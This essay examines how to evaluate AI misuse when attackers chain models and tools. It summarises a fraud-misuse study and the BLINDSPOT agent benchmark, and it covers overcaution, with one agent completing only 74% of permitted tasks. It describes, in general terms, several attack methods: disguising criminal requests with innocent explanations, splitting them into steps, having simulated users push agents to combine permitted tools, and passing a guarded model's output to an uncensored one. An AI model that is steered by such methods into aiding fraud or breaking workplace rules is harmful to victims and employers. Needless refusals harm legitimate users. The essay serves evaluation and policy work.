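The UK AI Security Institute has tested how models respond over the whole course of a crime, but not how they work together. Its study, *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026), covers romance scams, identity theft and fraud that involves impersonating a company's chief executive. The researchers wrote versions of each for a person without technical skills, a technically skilled person and an organised group. Law enforcement and policy experts checked that the scenarios were realistic.

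Each test, or "long-form task", followed a crime through six stages, from planning it to reaching more victims. At each stage the testers sent a request and a follow-up, making twelve messages. They wrote two versions of every message, one openly criminal and one with an innocent explanation. Across 14 models, this came to 20,088 evaluations.

GPT-4.1 graded the answers from 1 to 6 on two scales. "Actionability" measured whether a criminal could use the answer directly, and "information access" measured whether the answer provided more than a web search would. On both scales, 1 meant a refusal and 2 meant generic information.

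Most answers were of little use to a criminal. Scores were 1 or 2 for 88.5% of answers on actionability and for 67.5% on information access. Only 5.6% were ready to use, which required a score of at least 4. The figure was 22.5% for two models whose safeguards had been removed. Innocent explanations raised the average score by 0.86 points for actionability and 1.20 points for information access.

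Mai and colleagues attribute that increase to decomposition. But they also split the openly criminal requests into the same twelve steps, so the comparison measures the effect of hiding the purpose, not of splitting the task.

The AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, a summary of the study, says the most helpful answers came almost entirely from open-weight models with weakened or missing safeguards. The paper only partly supports this. On information access, the two uncensored models scored 4 or more in 10.7% of answers, not far above the 7.5% for all models together. When requests came with innocent explanations, Mistral Medium had the highest predicted average on that scale, although nobody had removed its safeguards.

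The type of criminal made little difference to the results, but skill may still matter in real fraud. The organised group had the same number of messages as the lone beginner and no additional tools, so it couldn't use most of a group's advantages. Each model also worked alone, so the study can't show what a fraudster would achieve by taking the innocent parts from a guarded model and the rest from an uncensored one, or by adding fake images and voices.

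### Agents that combine tools

*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, September 2026) comes closer to testing combinations. The benchmark puts an AI agent in a simulated workplace with files, messages, payments and rules about who may do what. Another model plays a user who tries to get the agent to break the rules. It reads each reply before writing its next message, and conversations average about 15 turns.

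They tested 13 models and sorted the attacks into five broad groups. In one group, the user gets the agent to combine several tools, each of which it may use for ordinary work. These attacks had the highest success rate against every model. The table gives the results for five models as percentages. The last two columns show the share of test situations that led to at least one unsafe action in one run and in ten runs.

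| Model | Combining tools | Other four groups | One run | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 1–2 | 3 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 2–5 | 5 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15 | 9–14 | 13 | 35 |
| GPT-4o | 28 | 18–24 | 23 | 51 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 66 | 53–61 | 59 | 87 |

Combining tools was the worst case for all 13 models, but often by a small margin. The benchmark contains a little over 2,500 conversations. If these were spread evenly over the models and attack groups, each percentage would be based on about 40 conversations, too few to distinguish 3% from 2%. The consistency across models is better evidence, although they all faced the same scenarios, and the scenarios that required several tools may simply have been harder.

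GPT-4o failed in 23% of situations on the first run and in 51% within ten runs. If every run in every situation had carried the same 23% risk, 93% of situations would have produced a failure within ten runs, so some situations were much riskier than others. An evaluator therefore has to run the repeated attempts, because she can't calculate the risk from a persistent attacker using the result of a single attempt.

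Asif and colleagues also measured how much caution interfered with permitted work by giving the agents permitted tasks that closely resembled the prohibited ones. Claude Opus 4.6 acted unsafely in 4% of attacks and completed 74% of the permitted tasks, while Llama 3.3 70B acted unsafely in 7% and completed 98%. A company that compared only unsafe actions would choose Claude, but its staff might then be unable to get their work done.

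BLINDSPOT tests a single agent with tools that its employer provides. In this test, nobody can take a refused request to a second model, as one attacker in Cisco's logs did. BLINDSPOT's results show that combining tools makes an agent harder to keep safe, but they don't measure how much an attacker gains by combining several AI models.

### Trials with people

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that evaluators should measure what people can do with AI, not just what AI can do. They recommend testing three groups: people with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI system alone, and people with the AI system. They include the AI system alone because a person may only pass on the model's answer. If the model does as well alone as it does with a person, a safeguard that depends on the attacker lacking skill will not help.

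To study chains, evaluators would need to change this design slightly by giving the comparison group the unguarded model as well as web search. Otherwise the trial would measure the benefit of having AI at all, and the developer of the guarded model would be blamed for help that anyone could already get.

Few existing trials are strong enough to settle such questions. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of harmful tasks. Four did not give the number of participants, two had ten or fewer people in each group, and only one released its data. A result of "no significant difference" may just mean that the trial was too small to detect one. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers decide in advance how large an effect would be worrying, recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it, and claim safety only if the data rule out an effect that large.

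In the worked example, if each person attempts one task, a trial needs about 40 people per group to have a 95% chance of detecting a rise from 8% to 40%. To detect the monitor's reduction from 40% to 25%, it needs about 250 per group. Trials with people can confirm a large uplift at reasonable cost, but simulated attackers are more practical for comparing safeguards or searching through many combinations.

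Participants also can't attempt the real harm, so researchers must use safe substitutes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest scoring tasks on features such as the expertise and tools they require, then checking whether results on one task predict results on similar ones. They have not yet tried this on real data. The two biology studies that CSIS describes are a reason for caution because a person who can write a good protocol may not be able to carry it out.

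### Whether the results can be trusted

A simulated attacker may be weaker than a real one. In BLINDSPOT, a user who couldn't see the agent's replies caused an unsafe action in 11% of attacks on GPT-4o, compared with 22% for a user who could. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 1% and 4%. Mai and colleagues used fixed messages, so a criminal who rephrased requests after a refusal would probably have got more help than they found.

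A simulated attacker can also be too strong. It doesn't get bored or fear arrest, and it may learn from the grader whether it has succeeded, which a real fraudster often can't know until he has approached a victim. Evaluators can therefore test both a simple attacker and a skilled, adaptive one, and report both results. If the uplift is large for both, the attacker's exact skill matters less. If it appears only for the skilled one, the developer needs to know how common such skill is among real attackers.

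Automatic graders make mistakes too. When Asif and colleagues judged conversations only by the agent's final reply, they missed 22% of the unsafe actions. An agent may write a cautious message after it has sent the file. Combining automatic checks of the agent's actions with a model's judgement reduced the misses to 3%. These figures measure agreement with the benchmark's own final labels, so they don't account for any errors in those labels.

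If a grader missed 22% of successes, the 40 in the worked example would become 31 and the 8 would become 6, reducing the apparent uplift from 32 points to 25. The ratio would stay at about 5 if the grader missed the same share in both cases. The shares might differ, though, because an unguarded model's crude work may be easier to recognise as a failure than a convincing answer with a hidden mistake. Kaunismaa and colleagues' better grading method still missed about half of the errors they had planted.

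Human judgement is also imperfect. In the fraud study, experts' agreement with one another on actionability was 0.85, where 1 is perfect, while GPT-4.1's agreement with the experts was 0.72. On information access, the two figures were similar, at 0.76 among the experts and 0.79 between GPT-4.1 and the experts. The best use of experts' limited time is probably to check a random sample from each combination, so that the evaluator can estimate the grader's error rate for each and correct for it.

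A chain's test results also go out of date whenever any of its components changes. Vaccaro and colleagues worry that a trial with people can take months while new models appear every few weeks. They propose predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and running a new trial only as an occasional check or when the prediction is alarming. The idea is sensible, but their review contains just nine uplift ratios, from five studies with different tasks. That is far too little data to predict uplift reliably for one model, let alone for a combination.

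For now, repeating automated tests is more realistic. The evaluator can keep the tasks and replace only the components that have changed. She should track the baseline as well as the uplift. If a new unguarded model raised the baseline from 8% to 35% and the combined rate from 40% to 45%, the guarded model's uplift would fall from 32 points to 10. Its developer could report a large improvement even though attackers were succeeding more often.

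### Releasing the test material

A detailed test of a successful attack is also a guide to carrying it out. Mai and colleagues therefore give their messages, full grading rules and code only to verified researchers. Rodriguez and colleagues used 50 hacking challenges that are not public, which also means a model can't have seen the answers during training.

Secrecy makes it harder to find mistakes or selective reporting. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI institutes keep a restricted register where researchers record their plans before collecting data, and that independent experts review the methods. Zhang proposes a public register of the attackers each developer has tested against, leaving out dangerous details. Both registers would make it harder for a company to change its definition of the attacker after seeing the results.

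The most sensitive detail of a chain test is often which combination of components worked best. A public report could give the success rates and describe the components only by type, such as "a small open-weight model", while a restricted version named the components and included the tasks. Outsiders would have to trust the people who could read the restricted version, but they could still see how large the problem was and how well the evaluator had measured it.

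### What to report

A reader needs six pieces of information to interpret the result of a chain test. The table shows how an evaluator might report the worked example, with further invented details.

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Components and versions | Guarded model, version 3.1; unguarded model, version 2.0; both tested in November, with and without the monitor |
| Attacker's budget | One person with basic programming skills, $500 and two days |
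| Baselines | 2% with the guarded model alone, 8% with the unguarded model alone |
| Number of attempts | One at each of 100 tasks |
| False alarms | The monitor blocked 30 of 10,000 harmless conversations |
| Untested combinations | Anything with an agent framework, an image tool or a second unguarded model |

Without a list of the untested combinations, a reader could take a 25% success rate as the most an attacker could achieve, when an agent framework that nobody tested might raise it. The next evaluator can also use the list to decide where to begin. Evaluators may be tempted to leave it out because it makes their work look incomplete.

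## Who should test combinations, and what the results should decide

Claude 3 Opus, made by Anthropic, and Llama 2 70B, made by Meta, together wrote flawed code that neither model could reliably write alone. Neither company sold the combination or could have seen all of it in its own records, so it is not obvious who should test a whole chain.

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, studies how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to an attack. When several parties contribute, each can reasonably say another could have prevented the harm. There are three main views on who should act, each with a good argument.

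### Testing by developers

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is draft guidance on large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten public safety. It is mainly for the companies that build these models, because those companies know the most about a model and control its initial release. They also have versions without safeguards, which show the most an attacker could do with the model.

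If developers find a dangerous combination before they publish a model's weights, they can still hold the model back. After publication they can only warn people, because they no longer control the model, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

Developers also have to keep testing, because a guarded model that adds nothing to an attack now may complete one after another company releases a better open-weight model. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) describes evaluation before release as a way to guide the release decision and refine safeguards afterwards.

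A developer can't test everything an attacker might use. It can download open-weight models, but it may need permission to attack a rival's guarded model. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that developers waive their terms of service for red teams, but each developer can waive only its own terms.

### Defence at the point of harm

Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, because the model lacks context. Operators of other systems often have it. An email provider can check the attachment as well as the text, and a social media company knows whose picture a user has posted. Police can obtain and combine records from several companies, which no single developer can do.

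These defences also work against attackers who use no AI. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that existing controls, such as those on dangerous physical materials, may affect the real risk much more than a model does. It suggests that developers work with companies that make DNA to order to improve how those companies spot dangerous orders. Good screening would stop such an order whichever models the customer had used.

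This approach is weakest where harm comes quickly or nobody can stop it. A student can make a sexual image of a classmate on his own computer and show it to others in person, so no platform handles it. When software makers fix a flaw, attackers now try to exploit it within days, before many organisations have installed the fix. Moving all the responsibility to the point of harm would also put the burden on schools, small firms and victims, who chose neither the model nor its safeguards.

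### Judging only the added risk

The third view is that a release should be judged only by its marginal risk, as it is often called, which is the risk it adds to what attackers already have. Without that comparison, almost any useful tool would seem too risky to release. Text editors and search engines help with many crimes, but withdrawing one company's version would prevent very few of them.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute adopts this standard. It asks developers to assess a new model against the models and other digital tools that attackers can already get. For rare, severe events, its appendix on cyberattacks suggests multiplying the harm by how much the model increases the likelihood of that harm. This is the uplift from the previous section, weighted by the severity of the harm.

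The standard is fair to developers of open models because it doesn't blame them for help that anyone could get elsewhere. But its results depend on the baseline, which is what attackers can already do without the model, and a developer who wants to release a model has a reason to exaggerate it. An evaluator should therefore measure the baseline instead of accepting the developer's estimate.

### Whether a harmless answer counts against the model

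Suppose a guarded model writes an ordinary piece of code, and an attacker uses another model to turn it into something harmful. People who want developers to test combinations would count this against the guarded model, because the attack would have failed without it. People who favour defence at the point of harm would not, because the model would have been wrong to refuse.

A model's answer can be harmless in itself and still contribute to harm when an attacker combines it with other tools. Similarly, a pharmacist who sells cold medicine does nothing wrong when a buyer turns it into an illegal drug, but many countries limit how much of certain cold medicines one person can buy because the sales contribute to the harm. A harmless answer can therefore be a reason to monitor accounts or check who is asking, even when it is no reason to train the model to refuse.

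Refusal is usually the most expensive response, because it affects every honest user who makes the same request. It is worth the cost only if

a × Δ × H > h × c

Here, a is the number of attackers making the request, Δ is how much a refusal lowers each one's chance of success, and H is the harm of a successful attack. The number of honest users making the request is h, and c is how much each of them loses from a refusal.

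With one attacker among 10,000 users and a Δ of 0.32, as in the worked example, a successful attack would have to be about 31,000 times as bad as one needless refusal to justify refusing. That could easily be true of an attack on a hospital, but probably not of a minor fraud. If the attacker can get an equally good answer elsewhere, Δ is zero, and refusing burdens honest users without preventing any harm.

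Developers have options between answering everyone and refusing everyone. For chemistry and biology, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests basic identity checks for abilities with many legitimate uses and some potential for misuse. It suggests proof of affiliation with an institution where the potential harm is more serious, and very restricted access where legitimate uses are rare. This would avoid refusing most researchers, although it favours those at established institutions over independent ones.

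### Components that others could replace

Even if Δ is zero for every component that has a substitute, a group of similar components can still add risk. Evaluators therefore need to remove them together.

Suppose two companies offer equally good guarded models. An attacker succeeds in 8% of tasks without these models and in 40% with one or both of them. Each company can correctly say that withdrawing only its own model would not lower that 40%, but withdrawing both would lower it to 8%.

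The same problem discourages companies from adding safeguards. In the worked example, a monitor on the guarded model reduced the attacker's success rate from 40% to 25%. If only one of the two companies installs it, the attacker uses the other model and the rate stays at 40%, while that company's users put up with false alarms. If both install it, the rate could fall to 25%, provided the attacker can't evade the monitors by dividing requests between the companies. Limits on cold medicine sales work because they apply to every pharmacy. This is a good argument for common rules for comparable services, and against letting each company use the other as an excuse for not adding safeguards.

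Small increases in an attacker's success rate can also accumulate. If a regulator accepted any release that added less than five percentage points, ten releases that each added three would raise the rate from 8% to 38%. None would break the rule, because each developer would compare its model with a baseline that included all the earlier ones.

An example from the U.S. AI Safety Institute shows how the additions can grow. If a model automates a task that takes up 20% of an attacker's time, the attacker can make 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times as many attacks. The figures below extend the example to four models, each of which automates a different fifth of the original work.

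| Models released | Attacks, compared with the start | Increase over the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 times | 25% |
| 2 | 1.67 times | 33% |
| 3 | 2.5 times | 50% |
| 4 | 5 times | 100% |

All four models save the attacker the same amount of time, but the last one appears four times as dangerous as the first. If the developers had released them in a different order, a different company would have got the worst result. The example assumes perfect efficiency, and the institute warns that real effects are unlikely to be this simple. Still, it shows that a model's added risk depends partly on when it is released.

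Evaluators could report two baselines, one with everything available today and one fixed at an earlier date. Today's baseline shows whether holding back the new model would help. The fixed baseline shows whether attackers' total capability has grown enough to justify action on all such models, or more spending on defence. Using only the fixed baseline would be unfair, because evaluators would attribute the effects of everything released since that date to the newest model.

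### What the official texts ask

The US guidance is still a draft. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the institute revised it after comments from more than 70 experts and accepted further comments until 15 March 2025. The regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert lists no further steps since that consultation closed.

The European Union's Code of Practice is finished and has more force. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, covers only the most advanced models. The independent experts who led the drafting expected it to apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

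| | US draft | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Recommends tests with added software and inside finished products | Signatories match the tool access they expect in real use |
| Modifications | Recommends fine-tuning the model to find its best performance | Signatories test safeguards against attacks such as fine-tuning |
| Other companies' models | Includes them in the baseline | Lists them among possible sources of risk |
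| After release | Recommends monitoring and updated risk assessments | Signatories monitor use and update their reports |

Both texts cover tools and modifications, but neither expressly requires a developer to test its model together with another company's. The US draft comes closest in its appendix on chemistry and biology, which includes specialised AI models among the tools that testers might give a general-purpose model. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, had earlier gone further in its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), asking the institute to address misuse that spreads through systems of several agents.

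A strict reader could still find a duty to test combinations in the Code, because signatories promise to match the skill of likely attackers at "model elicitation", and a likely attacker may well use a second model. But the Code defines elicitation as bringing out the abilities of the model under test. When the guarded model does only harmless work and another model does the rest, a company could argue that the result doesn't measure its own model's abilities. An explicit sentence in the Code on whether companies must test combinations would settle this.

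The rules on updates leave a similar gap. Signatories must update their risk report when their model gains access to additional tools or they have other reasons to think the assessment is materially wrong. A powerful new open-weight model from another company might be such a reason, but the Code doesn't list it as an example. Companies can also skip the regular six-monthly update if their own model hasn't changed, even though attackers may have new combinations available.

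Under the Code, a company also need not protect a model against theft if a more capable one is already free to download, which is sensible because a thief would gain little. The Code also requires less work for a model that is about as safe as one already assessed. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that releases three sizes of Claude at once and concentrates its effort on the largest.

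A company may disregard minor increases in ability when it makes this comparison, so many small increases could add up. The European Commission's text limits the problem by requiring a full risk assessment before a new model can serve as the reference for the next one. That assessment would catch the accumulated risk only if it covered the total risk, including what attackers can do with other companies' models.

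Developers' safety policies often don't specify whether an attacker has access to other models. Several of the policies that Zhang surveyed don't describe an attacker at all. Magic's policy is more useful because it assumes an attacker with enough computing power to run and fine-tune open-weight models. In practice, some companies do more than the official texts call for. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that its external testers had succeeded with Claude Fable 5.1 and a weaker model.

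### What open components are good for

Restricting the open components could reduce the risk from chains, but many people depend on them. Maor (2026), in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, says organisations adopt them for lower costs, data privacy and greater control, but warns that many of these organisations neglect the risks.

Defenders need security tools they can change, because a tester who finds an unusual flaw can't wait for a company to approve each experiment. Researchers also need open weights to study how safeguards fail. They could not have trained safeguards away, or filtered training data and measured how long the effect lasted, if they could only send questions to a model. Much of what the public knows about open models' weaknesses comes from this kind of access.

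Illustrators can adapt an open image model to their own style and keep using it if a company changes its product or closes. Some protections for people's photos also depend on open components. A ban on segmenters, for example, would hinder BlurGuard as well as attackers.

These benefits don't justify every release. A model variant made to produce sexual images of a named person has few honest uses, and removing it from a website does artists almost no harm. The choice is hardest for a capable general model, because its benefits and dangers come from the same abilities. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests releasing such models in stages, for example starting with security professionals who can fix flaws before attackers find them. Z.ai took a similar approach with GLM-5.3, but its partners had only about two weeks of early access.

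### Dividing the work

Developers can test their models in combination with the best open-weight models and common tools before release without anyone's permission, and can repeat the test when a much better open model appears. This testing should be a condition of releasing an advanced model, since it costs little compared with training one.

Anyone testing combinations of guarded models from different companies needs access to all of them. Signatories of the EU Code already promise to give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. An evaluator chosen by several companies could test their models together if its confidentiality agreements allowed it. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finalised a voluntary framework in August 2026 for testing the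 hacking abilities of advanced US models. Government programmes of this kind could also test combinations.

Such work needs skilled staff. When the EU Code came out, the experts who had led its drafting urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

The results should then go to whoever can prevent the most harm with the least disruption to honest users. If an attack depends on one safeguarded model that nothing else can replace, its developer should restrict access or delay the release. If several models would work equally well, a regulator should set the same requirement for all of them. If every version of the attack exploits the same software flaw, testers should tell the software's maker first, because one fix could stop them all. If the attack depends on an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, the results should go to the platforms, police and organisations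 that will have to deal with the attacks.
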